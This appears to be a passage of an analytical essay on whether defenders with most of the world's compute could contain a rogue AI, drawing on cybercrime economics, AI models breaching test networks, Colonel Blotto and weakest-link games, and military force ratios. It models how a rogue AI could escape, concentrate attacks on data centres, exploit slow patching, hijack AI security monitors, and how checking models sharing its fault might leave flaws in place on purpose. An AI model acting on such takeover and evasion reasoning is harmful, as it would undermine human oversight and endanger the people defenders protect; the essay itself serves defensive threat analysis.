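The spam figures come from *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson and seven colleagues. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Tripling the income to cover all spam gives the $8 million in the table. This is the most direct of the five comparisons because both figures concern the same crime, but spam is unusually cheap to send.

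The spending totals for 2018 and 2024 are estimates by the market research firm Gartner of what customers pay for security products and services. The ransomware figure comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Dividing the spending totals by the ransomware figure exaggerates the defenders' effort, because companies also buy security to stop spies, fraudsters and dishonest employees. Using the criminologist Michael McGuire's estimate of $1.5 trillion in revenue instead understates the defenders' effort, because much of that revenue has little to do with breaking into computers. More than half of it comes from illegal online markets, and another third is the supposed value of stolen trade secrets.

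The 2020 figures come from *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, by the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They compare spending with losses, which can be far larger than what the criminals earn. In 2024 criminals shut down Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but the attack cost the company about $3 billion. Measuring the attackers' resources by losses would overestimate them by a factor of about 140 in this case.

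Criminals' revenue is a better guide than victims' losses to what attackers spend, since a gang that spends more than it earns will eventually go out of business. But revenue is only a rough upper limit, and it doesn't apply to spies or to a rogue AI that wants control more than money. Effective defences also distort the ratio of defence spending to either revenue or losses. If defences worked perfectly, criminals would earn nothing and victims would lose nothing, so both ratios would be infinite, but that wouldn't mean defenders needed infinitely more resources than attackers.

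Counting people avoids some of these problems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the larger number of defenders among the defenders' advantages. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated that 5.5 million people worked in the field in 2024. Microsoft was tracking about 1,500 hostile groups that year, and the table uses a guess of 50 people per group. With 500 people per group, the ratio of defenders to attackers would fall to about 7 to 1. Attackers can also outnumber defenders in some cases. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2024 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if those staff worked only on China.

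### When the same ratio gives different results

Even a perfectly measured ratio might not predict who wins. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy wants to break into an army's computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year testing the program. Brian defends the computer and has 10 million hours. After a year, Paddy has found about one bug and Brian about 10,000. But Brian's 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so he has probably missed Paddy's. (Anderson gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but the example's own numbers imply 10,000 and 1%.)

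Now suppose both sides work harder. Let N be the number of bugs, T the average hours needed to find a particular one, and A and D the hours that the attacker and defender spend. If the defender fixes every bug it finds, the average number that the attacker knows about and can still use is

N × (1 − exp(−A/T)) × exp(−D/T)

In every row of the table, the defender spends 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker.

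| Attacker's hours | Defender's hours | Bugs the defender has fixed | Bugs the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10% | 9 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 37 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Extra work searching for bugs helps the attacker at first, because the defender has missed most of the bugs the attacker finds. Eventually the defender has fixed nearly everything, and the attacker's work is wasted. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) found the same pattern more generally. When both sides invest more in computer security, attackers benefit at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

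The ratio of defender hours to attacker hours that the defender needs also falls as the attacker spends more. To leave an average of only 0.05 usable bugs, the defender has to spend 3 million times as many hours as an attacker who spends 1,000, but only about 10,000 times as many as an attacker who spends a million. This is because most of the defender's hours are due to the size of the program and hardly depend on the attacker.

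AI could supply the hours of testing. By the earlier estimate, a million H100e can run 5.3 million AI workers at once. If each tested as well as the people in Anderson's example, they would complete 10 billion hours in about 79 days. A rogue AI with 100 H100e would complete a million hours in the same time, so the last row of the table would apply. But this calculation covers only one of the many programs in use around the world.

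Real bugs also differ in how easy they are to find. If both sides found the easy ones first, the defender would be more likely to have fixed the bugs the attacker finds than the formula implies. Anderson mentioned three other things that could help defenders. Perhaps only 1% of bugs affect security, in which case Paddy would need a hundred helpers. One improvement to programmers' tools might remove a whole class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly, although Anderson doubted that they would, because it makes applications harder to write.

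### The price of a break-in

AI has already made some attacks much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, described tests on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had no planted way in.

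*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, and its quickest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had turned off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. A rogue AI wouldn't apply those safeguards to itself, so their absence matters less here than the absence of a security team. Real defenders might notice the intruder and disconnect the machines it was using. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues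 at RAND similarly say in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that AI is now too capable for the simpler tests, and that realistic ones need active defenders. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

Progress has also been fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

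At the earlier rental price of $2.50 an hour for each H100e, $168 pays for about 67 hours on one chip, or about four chips running for 15.4 hours. For the price of renting 460 H100e, the low end of the earlier range, a rogue AI could make about 160 such attempts a day. Most would probably go worse than the tests did, since people would be monitoring some of the target networks and the AI would not get the same head start. But a side with a tiny share of the world's compute could still afford a very large number of attempts.

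Defending a network continuously costs more than attacking it once. An AI guard that used compute at the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median run would cost a company about $96,000 a year, or 570 times as much as one attack. But if somebody attacked the company every week, the guard would cost only 11 times as much as the attacks, and if somebody attacked all the time, the costs would be equal. The guard would also be cheaper if most of it stayed off until something looked suspicious. CNAS (2025) warns that running costs could keep defenders from using AI to protect everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

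### The price of a repair

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' AI systems looked for flaws in widely used software and tried to repair them without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152, and the average repair took 45 minutes.

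The $152 cost of a repair is close to the $168 price of a break-in, but the two figures measure different things. A company's network may contain thousands of programs, so defending it could take many repairs. But many people can use the same repair. If a program runs on a million computers, a $152 repair costs about a hundredth of a cent per computer. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that once defenders have patched a flaw, attackers can never use it again.

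RAND's January 2026 report on future warfare, in which Burdette and colleagues include computer attack and defence among four competitions, also gives reasons to think that AI may favour defence. Attackers now have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, but AI could write software with far fewer flaws, as ScienceBlog explains. This would help defenders more than attackers, because a flaw that never reaches customers needs no patch. But the AI systems that write and guard the software could become targets. An intruder who took control of a company's AI security monitor could get into its whole network. The models that check software might also share the rogue AI's fault, like Zador's protector robots, and leave flaws in place on purpose.

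### Who fixes the flaw first

A patch protects only the computers that install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the systems affected by serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median time before mass attacks appeared was five days. If a constant share of the remaining systems is patched each day, about 94% are still vulnerable after five days. If half of the remaining systems were patched each day instead, only 3% would be, a thirtyfold reduction that doesn't require finding more bugs.

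AI may make delays in installing patches more dangerous, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed. But owners often have good reasons to wait. A hospital or power company may need to test a patch first, because a faulty one could shut down the same machines that an attacker would.

Several assessments therefore predict that the balance between attackers and defenders will change over time. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will have an advantage in the near term but says defence could scale better later. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* warns that attackers will have an opportunity while defenders are slow to adopt AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, but only if AI does their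 work reliably and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges the United States to start fixing its systems immediately, because most assessments suggest that China already has similar models or will have them in just under a year.

A rogue AI that escaped from the company with the best model could attack before most defenders had a comparable model. If the company had already used that model to fix the world's most important software, and owners had installed the fixes, the same AI would find much less to attack, even if the two sides' shares of compute were unchanged.

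No fixed ratio of defender to attacker compute is always enough for defence, because the outcome also depends on how quickly fixes are installed. An aligned side that fixes a flaw everywhere before anyone exploits it may need less compute than the attackers who keep looking for it. But if owners take months to install the fix, even 99% of the world's compute may not protect the unpatched machines.

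## Spreading a defence across many targets: Colonel Blotto games

Even with 99% of the world's compute, the aligned side has to decide where to use it. If it divides it equally to defend a thousand data centres, each gets about a tenth of the compute that a rogue side with the other 1% could use to attack it. The rogue side may have far less to protect, which would let it use all its compute to attack a single data centre.

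Game theorists study this problem with the Colonel Blotto game. Two sides each divide a fixed budget among several targets without knowing how the other has divided its own. Whichever side puts more into a target wins it, and each side tries to win as many targets as it can. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), Émile Borel described the game in 1921, and Gross and Wagner solved it for two targets in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. Their solution remained the most advanced for more than fifty years.

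### Why a defender has to be unpredictable

Suppose there are three targets and each side has 6 units. If one side always puts 2 units into each target, the other can put in 3, 3 and 0 and win two. But 3, 3, 0 loses to 4, 0, 2, which loses to 0, 3, 3. Any fixed division can be beaten by an opponent who can predict it, because the opponent can give up the best-defended target and win the other two.

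A bigger budget solves this only if it is much bigger. If a defender with 12 units puts 4 into each of three targets, an attacker with 6 units can put them all into one target and win it. The defender needs 18 units to match those 6 everywhere. In general, if ties go to the defender, it can be certain of holding all n targets only if it has at least n times the attacker's budget.

A side without that much should choose its amounts at random. When both sides have 6 units, the best method makes the amount at each target equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, while keeping the total for the three targets at 6. An opponent who puts x units into a target, up to 4, wins it with probability x/4. However the opponent divides its 6 units, it can't expect to win more than 6/4 = 1.5 targets, or half of them. Knowing the method doesn't help the opponent unless it can also see the amounts.

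An AI can easily choose at random, but many defences are hard to move or hide. A rogue AI that had broken into the defenders' systems might also see how they had allocated their defences.

### What the weaker side can expect to win

Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more targets. Let A be the aligned side's budget and R the rogue side's smaller one. If R is at least 2/n of A, the aligned side should give each target a random amount between 0 and 2A/n. An attack with x units then succeeds with probability nx/(2A), so the rogue side's R units win nR/(2A) targets on average. As a fraction of all the targets, that is

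R / (2A)

The rogue side can guarantee this average by leaving each target alone with probability 1 − R/A and otherwise attacking with a random amount from the same range the aligned side uses. It therefore fights on equal terms at a fraction R/A of the targets and wins half of those fights. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this strategy "guerrilla warfare". The hard part of the proof was showing that both sides can draw their amounts this way without ever exceeding their budgets.

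Suppose the rogue side has 10 units and the aligned side has 90. R/A is 1/9, so with 18 or more targets the rogue side expects to win 1/18 of them, or about 5.6%. With nine or fewer it wins nothing, because the aligned side can put 10 units into each. For numbers in between, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the rogue side's fraction as

2/n − 2A/(n²R)

| Targets | Aligned units per target, on average | Fraction the rogue side wins | Number it wins, on average |
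|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.0% | 0.2 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 4.2% | 0.5 |
| 18 | 5 | 5.6% | 1 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 5.6% | 10 |

Adding targets helps the weaker side because the defence gets thinner everywhere while the attacker can still concentrate its units. The fraction stops rising at 18 targets. From that point, the aligned side never puts more than 10 units into any one target, so the rogue side has enough units to match it at any target. Extra targets then increase both sides' wins in the same proportion.

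A rogue side with 1% of the total budget wins nothing if there are 99 targets or fewer. With 198 or more, it wins about 0.5% of them on average, half of what it would win if wins were proportional to budgets. With 10,000 targets, that is about 50. If the aligned side's chips were spread evenly over the targets, capturing 50 would raise the rogue share of compute from 1% to about 1.5%.

Being predictable roughly doubles these losses. In the game with 180 targets, a defender who always put half a unit into each would lose 19 targets to an attacker who knew this, instead of an average of 10.

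Luck also helps the weaker side. Kovenock and Roberson describe a version of the game, solved by Friedman in 1958, in which a side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the units placed there. Both sides should spread their units evenly over equally valuable targets, and a side with 10% of the units wins 10% of the targets on average. Neither side can do better by learning the other's plan, so neither needs to keep its plan secret.

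### When one success is enough

In the games described so far, a defender who loses one target loses nothing else. People say of many conflicts, though, that the attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) note in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* that a US congressional inquiry said this about terrorists after the attacks of September 11.

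Economists call this a weakest-link contest. Suppose the defender has k times the attacker's budget, both spread their effort evenly over n targets, and each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the effort there. The defender holds any one target with probability k/(k + 1), so it holds all of them with probability

(k / (k + 1))^n

With one target, the defender needs k = 1 for an even chance. With ten targets it needs k = 13.9, and with a hundred, k = 144. The advantage it needs soon becomes about 1.44 times the number of targets.

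The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of targets if the side that puts more effort into a target always wins it. Paarporn and Marden solve this case when each side has to keep to its budget only on average, so an attacker can save up for a larger attack. The attacker puts everything into one random target, and the defender, not knowing which, puts the same random amount into each of them. Since the defender has to match the attacker at all n targets, it does as well as it would defending one target against an attacker with n times the budget. If the defender's budget is k times the attacker's, it holds every target with probability 1 − n/(2k) when k is at least n, and k/(2n) when k is smaller. It needs k = n for an even chance and k = 5n for a 90% chance.

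The table shows how likely an aligned side with 99 times the rogue side's budget is to hold every target.

| Targets | More effort always wins | Chance equals share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 75% | 61% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.004% |

In the version where more effort always wins, the aligned side could hold up to 99 targets with certainty if the rogue side couldn't save up effort. But a limit on chips doesn't prevent saving up, because a rogue AI could spend months preparing an attack that it carries out in an hour.

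Capturing one data centre out of a thousand would probably not give the rogue side victory, which makes the table less alarming. The weakest-link model fits better if each target is a laboratory that could make a deadly pathogen. Even then, a single attack may need many successes in a row. The attack in the easier of the two network simulations described earlier took 32 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each step, the attack would succeed only 19% of the time.

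If the rogue side's goal is to eliminate humanity, the positions are reversed, because people need only one refuge to survive. Suppose there were ten refuges, the rogue side had 1 unit to the aligned side's 99, and whichever side put more effort into a refuge always won it. By the same formula, the rogue side's chance of taking all ten would be about 1 in 2,000.

### When to leave targets undefended

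With enough targets, defending them all may not be worth the resources. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a weakest-link contest in which each side decides how many resources to commit and luck affects the result at each target. They find that when there are many targets, the defender expects to gain nothing from the conflict, even if each target is easier to defend than to attack, and sometimes surrenders without committing any resources.

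As Kovenock and colleagues explain, a defender with n targets always fights only if winning is worth at least n − 1 times as much to it as to the attacker. If winning is worth five times as much, the defender always fights when there are six targets or fewer. With 11 targets, it gives up half the time. When it does fight, it defends all of them, because holding ten of the 11 is worth no more than holding none.

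A government that understood the danger should rarely give up, because people would value keeping control of the world so highly, but a company that considered only its own losses might.

Backups let a defender leave some targets undefended without giving up. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models a defender who has to keep several networks working, some of which contain backups. A target with no substitute adds 1 to the defender's exposure, while a group of m targets that can replace each other adds 1/m. Ten irreplaceable targets have an exposure of 10. Giving each a backup reduces this to 5, and giving each two backups reduces it to about 3.3. The defender's strength relative to the attacker rises by the same factor as exposure falls.

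In each group with backups, the defender should secretly choose at most one target to guard and leave the rest open. The attacker has to hit every target in the group because it doesn't know which one is guarded. This would suit an aligned side that could run its emergency communications from any of several sites. It would be less useful for protecting dangerous materials, because each extra store would be another place to steal them from.

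### Attacking a known defence

Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, study a different problem, in which one side has already deployed its forces and the other, knowing where they are, must decide how to divide its own. They assume that neither side can move units between battlefields once the fighting starts.

If combat follows Lanchester's square law, an attacker that wants to destroy as many enemy units as possible should send each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to win, with at most one exception. Sending too small a force is wasteful, since an attacker that sends half of what it needs loses all of it and destroys only about 13% of the defenders.

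The best sites to attack depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker has 30 units and five sites have 5, 8, 10, 13 and 20 equally effective defenders. To win as many sites as possible, it should start with the weakest and take the three with 5, 8 and 10 defenders. To destroy as many defenders as possible, it should attack the sites with 10 and 20. This uses its whole force and destroys 30 defenders, but wins only two sites.

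Slavík and Švígler prove that finding the most destructive plan is NP-hard, but they also give an exact method that is practical when the forces are small enough whole numbers. An attacker that only wants to win as many sites as possible has a much easier task, because it only has to sort them by the force each requires. The difficulty of the computation therefore gives little protection to a defence that the rogue side can see. The defender would do better to hide how it divides its forces or to keep changing the division.

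### How people play these games

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, had 128 students divide tokens among eight boxes. In each pair, one player had 200 tokens and the weaker player had 120. When the player with more tokens in a box always won it, the weaker players won 29% of the boxes, compared with a theoretical prediction of 30%. When a player's chance of winning a box equalled their share of the tokens in it, the weaker players won 36%, compared with a prediction of 37.5%.

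The players' methods also broadly matched the theory. When the larger amount always won, the weaker players often left some boxes empty, while the stronger players often put something into every box. But players who faced changing opponents tended to put similar amounts into the same box from round to round. Players did this less when they kept the same opponent, who could have learned the pattern, and in that case the weaker players didn't do it at all.

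In the weakest-link experiment by Kovenock and colleagues, 96 students played a game with four targets. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned 40 or 80 for winning at least one. When the side that committed more to a target always won it, attackers mostly chose a single target and defenders covered all four, as predicted. In an earlier version of the study, which Kovenock and Roberson cite, attackers chose a single target more than 80% of the time.

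When the results depended partly on luck, attackers should have spread their tokens over all four targets. They did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked at most one. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one target seems natural when one success is enough to win. With the 40-token prize, spreading the predicted amount evenly would give the attacker a 52% chance of winning against a defender who played as predicted, compared with 44% for putting it all into one target.

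Both sides in the weakest-link experiment spent more than the theory predicted. The Blotto players couldn't do this because their budgets were fixed, which may partly explain why their results were so close to the predictions. Neither experiment tested an imbalance like 99 to 1, or a game with hundreds of targets. An AI might also avoid the students' habits of repeating themselves and concentrating their resources when they should have spread them out.

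### One patch for every copy, and one flaw in every copy

All of these games assume that a unit used at one target can't help at another. This is true of a guard at a data centre, but a software patch can protect every machine that runs the same program. Suppose the aligned side divides 99 units among 1,000 machines. Each gets about 0.1, so a rogue side with 1 unit could overpower about ten of them. Now suppose the aligned side uses 1 of its units on a patch that adds a full unit of protection to every machine, and divides the other 98 as before. Each machine then has about 1.1 units, which is more than the rogue side has in total.

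Kovenock and Roberson's survey includes a model of this kind of shared protection, which they call an infrastructure investment, with military examples such as a command centre that serves every battlefield. Suppose two sides compete for 1,000 targets worth 10 units each, and each side's gain is the value of the targets it wins minus the resources it uses. Without an investment, neither side expects to gain anything, because each spends as much as it wins on average. If one side can spend 100 units to add 5 units of force at every target, it expects to gain 4,900 units. Its opponent still expects to gain nothing, and about half the time doesn't attack at all.

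In that model, only one side has a shared investment. In computer security the attacker can have one too, since a method that breaks into one machine may work on every machine with the same flaw. If both sides' work applies to every copy, a thousand identical machines are in effect one target. The aligned side then keeps its full advantage of 99 to 1, but if it loses that contest it may lose every machine. The number of different programs is therefore a better measure of how thinly the defenders have to spread their effort than the number of computers.

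Using a greater variety of software helps ensure that some of the aligned side's systems survive, but uniformity is better if a single break-in would be a disaster. Suppose again that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the effort. If all 1,000 machines run the same program, there is a 1% chance of losing all of them. If they run ten unrelated programs, with 100 machines each, and both sides spread their effort evenly, the average loss is still 1% of the machines. The chance of losing at least some of them rises to about 10%, but the chance of losing all of them becomes negligible.

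Some defensive work has to be done separately for each target, even when everyone runs the same software. Somebody has to install the patch on each machine, check each data centre for intruders and make sure no technician has taken a bribe. AI guards could do much of the checking, but if they were all copies of one model, a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest. The aligned side could use models from several developers instead, but it would have to test and repair each separately, which would divide its effort again.

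## Force ratios in conventional war and counterinsurgency

In the Colonel Blotto game, a side can take a target by committing slightly more to it than its opponent does. Army officers usually want a bigger margin. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, because defenders can dig in, hide and choose their ground. As in the Blotto game, even a small side can reach that ratio at the point of attack if the larger side spreads its forces too thinly.

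### The 3:1 rule and its critics

Versions of the rule have circulated in the US Army possibly since the American Civil War, according to the Dupuy Institute. In the 1980s the rule was central to a long argument about whether NATO could hold off a Soviet attack, which the institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the rule to argue that the Soviets couldn't win quickly in central Europe. Joshua Epstein, the critic of Lanchester's laws, disputed it, citing battle records collected by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned the records, Dupuy defended them in 1989, and the journal's editors then stopped the debate.

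People mean different things by the three-to-one rule. Mearsheimer used it to describe the force ratio an attacker needs on each main line of advance. The US Army's 2014 manual FM 6-0 said that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against a force three times as strong. A version in RAND's combat models implied that an attacker with three times the defender's numbers would also lose three times as many soldiers. The Dupuy Institute found only one battle in 243 that came close to this pattern, and one in 628 in a more modern set.

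The Dupuy Institute has also compared force ratios with results, and the table combines some of its categories. The older battles come from the institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), and the modern ones are fights between forces of roughly division size.

| Attacker's strength relative to defender's | Attackers won, 1600–1900 | Attackers won, 1904–1991 |
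|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 54% of 13 | 18% of 11 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 54% of 81 | 42% of 77 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% of 71 | 55% of 150 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% of 38 | 59% of 123 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 50% of 16 | 71% of 56 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 57% of 7 | 83% of 53 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 100% of 5 | 69% of 48 |
| Over 3.5 | 58% of 12 | 76% of 135 |

The manual's claim that attackers need a three-to-one advantage for an even chance of winning is wrong for these battles. Outnumbered attackers won 54% of the time in the older battles and about 39% in the modern ones.

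Numerical strength hardly seems to matter in the older battles and has a gradual effect in the modern ones. Tripling a modern attacker's relative strength multiplied its odds of winning by roughly 2.4, which corresponds to a decisiveness of about 0.8 in Tullock's formula. That is much lower than Lanchester's laws would suggest, and would give a small rogue side a better chance. But the figure is weak evidence about a fight at 1 to 99, because no attacker in the modern set had less than a fifth of the defender's strength, and the two with exactly a fifth both lost.

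The figure is probably also too low, because attackers choose when to fight. A general with fewer troops usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as better training, higher morale or a good position, which makes numbers look less important than they are. A rogue AI could also choose when to attack, so the results for outnumbered attackers may be a fair guide to how a careful AI's attacks would go, though they would be a poor guide to its chances if defenders forced it to fight.

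Numbers matter more when the two armies are alike. In the American Civil War, both sides had similar soldiers, weapons and training, and most of their senior officers had attended the same academy. In the institute's set, outnumbered attackers won only two of 14 battles, while attackers with at least twice the defender's strength won six of nine. The results give a decisiveness of about 1.6, although 49 battles are too few for a reliable estimate.

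The same force ratio can have very different results when the armies differ in quality. In fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German forces succeeded in all 21 attacks where they had about twice the defenders' strength or more. Soviet forces failed in four of the nine attacks where they had between 1.9 and 2.9 times the defenders' strength. The institute concludes that German divisions were two or three times as good as Soviet ones.

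The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy's claim that the side with greater combat power always prevails, once analysts adjust the numbers for surprise, terrain, defensive positions and the quality of the troops. A perfect record is less convincing if analysts choose these adjustments after they know who won than if they fix the values in advance and then predict new battles.

### What the rule would require

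Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, asked when the rule holds. They started with Lanchester's square law, under which each defender in a force outnumbered three to one has to be nine times as effective as each attacker for the two sides to be evenly matched.

Armies usually give up before they lose everyone, which can change how effective the defenders need to be. If both sides can tolerate the same percentage of losses, the defenders still need to be nine times as effective as the attackers. If the attackers give up after losing 30% of their force and the defenders after losing 50%, the defenders need to be only about six times as effective. Liang and Zhong also added random variation to the model, which gives the weaker side some chance of winning. With this variation and the same unequal tolerances, the defenders kept an advantage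 even when they were less than six times as effective.

This is a calculation rather than a test, since Liang and Zhong didn't fit the model to any battles. Nine to one is a very large advantage, about what the Me 262 jet had over the Mustang. Modern battle records suggest that trenches and familiar ground are usually worth less than that, though they may occasionally be worth as much. A computer system might give its defenders a larger advantage, or none if the attacker knows of a flaw that they don't.

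Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces predicts results better than how many soldiers it has. Modern weapons quickly kill troops in the open, so attackers need to use cover, spread out, coordinate infantry with artillery, and let small units act on their own. Defenders need several lines of positions with reserves behind them. Biddle found that common measures of material strength predicted the winners of wars little better than a coin toss.

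Two of Biddle's case studies show that large numerical advantages sometimes achieve little. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines using these methods, after years in which attackers with greater numerical advantages had failed to break through on the Western Front. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but a deep German defence stopped them. Case studies can't show how much each factor contributes on average.

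If Biddle is right, a rogue AI with better methods could beat aligned defenders who had more compute. But defenders who survived the first attacks might catch up quickly if they could work out what the rogue AI was doing. An army may need years to retrain its soldiers, while a developer can give a better method to every copy of a model at once.

### How many soldiers it takes to control a country

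Guerrillas avoid the battles that the 3:1 rule applies to. An older rule sets the number of government soldiers needed to fight each guerrilla, usually at ten or twelve. In 1966, Richard Clutterbuck, writing about the British campaign in Malaya, called this rule "a dangerous illusion."

Quinlivan compared the number of troops and police with the number of inhabitants instead in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Most of a government's forces have to protect people and cut guerrillas off from anyone who might help them, so the number required depends mainly on the size of the population. The United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants in peacetime, and the American force that policed its zone of occupied Germany had 2.2. India used 5.7 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants against militants in Punjab. The British had about 20 in both Malaya and Northern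 Ireland.

Quinlivan presented these cases as illustrations and warned that large forces don't guarantee success. But in 2003 he proposed 20 per 1,000 as a general benchmark, and the US Army's counterinsurgency manual adopted it in 2006. Small Wars Journal reports that the military's joint manual left the number out in 2009, and that by 2014 neither manual mentioned any force ratio.

The benchmark had little evidence behind it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that Quinlivan's conclusions came from only 13 cases, and McGrath's *Boots on the Ground* also questions the benchmark's assumptions. Even the figure for Malaya depends on which forces are counted. The British had 111,000 full-time soldiers and police for 5.5 million people, plus a part-time Home Guard of 210,000. Including the Home Guard raises the ratio from 20 to 58 per 1,000.

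Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) tested such rules by comparing the outcomes of 171 campaigns since the First World War with the number of troops per inhabitant in the area where the fighting took place. Governments with denser forces did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak. Friedman found no threshold, including 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, that reliably separated success from failure.

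Extra troops may help more than this suggests. Governments send more soldiers to the wars they are losing, so comparing different wars can hide how much those soldiers help. The results also depend on how analysts define success. They can find a stronger relationship between troop numbers and success if they count a stalemate as a success, on the grounds that the guerrillas didn't defeat the army.

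Large forces look more effective when measured by soldiers per guerrilla. In a study of 83 insurgencies, the Dupuy Institute found that governments with more than ten times as many fighters as the insurgents nearly always won. Some of these governments may have won because of their numbers, but others may have faced insurgents with too little support to recruit many fighters. An aligned side with 99% of compute couldn't assume that its 99 to 1 advantage would have the same effect, since a rogue AI might be small because it hides well rather than because it is weak.

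### Deitchman's model of guerrilla war

*A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (Deitchman, 1962) explains how guerrillas can defeat a larger and better-armed force. The guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them, while the soldiers don't know where the guerrillas are and have to search or fire blindly. The guerrillas' fire therefore follows Lanchester's square law, while the soldiers' fire follows his linear law.

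Let S be the number of soldiers and G the number of guerrillas. Let g be the rate at which each guerrilla kills soldiers, and s the rate at which each soldier finds and kills any particular guerrilla. Then

dS/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −sSG

Multiplying the first equation by sS and the second by g makes both right-hand sides equal to −gsSG. So sS(dS/dt) = g(dG/dt), which means that

sS² − 2gG

stays the same throughout the fight. The government wins if this is positive at the start, so it needs more than

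√(2gG/s)

soldiers. This number grows with the square root of the number of guerrillas, and shrinks with the square root of the soldiers' success in finding them.

Suppose a country has 5 million people and 1,000 guerrillas. Each soldier questions one randomly chosen person a day and always recognises a guerrilla, so s is 1 in 5 million per day. Each guerrilla kills a soldier every 100 days, so g is 0.01. The government then needs more than √(2 × 0.01 × 1,000 × 5,000,000) = 10,000 soldiers. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of guerrillas.

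| Guerrillas | Soldiers needed | Soldiers per guerrilla | Soldiers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 20 |

If the model is right, no fixed number of soldiers per guerrilla can be correct, because a smaller guerrilla force is easier to defeat but harder to find, and so ties down more soldiers for each of its members. One row of the table matches ten soldiers per guerrilla and another matches 20 soldiers per 1,000 people, but no row matches both.

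The model also gives some support to Quinlivan's idea. *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) describes a version in which soldiers without information choose targets at random from the whole population, as in this example. Doubling the population then halves s. If the number of guerrillas doubles too, the government needs exactly twice as many soldiers. The required force is therefore proportional to population if guerrillas are the same fraction of it everywhere, which they aren't in practice.

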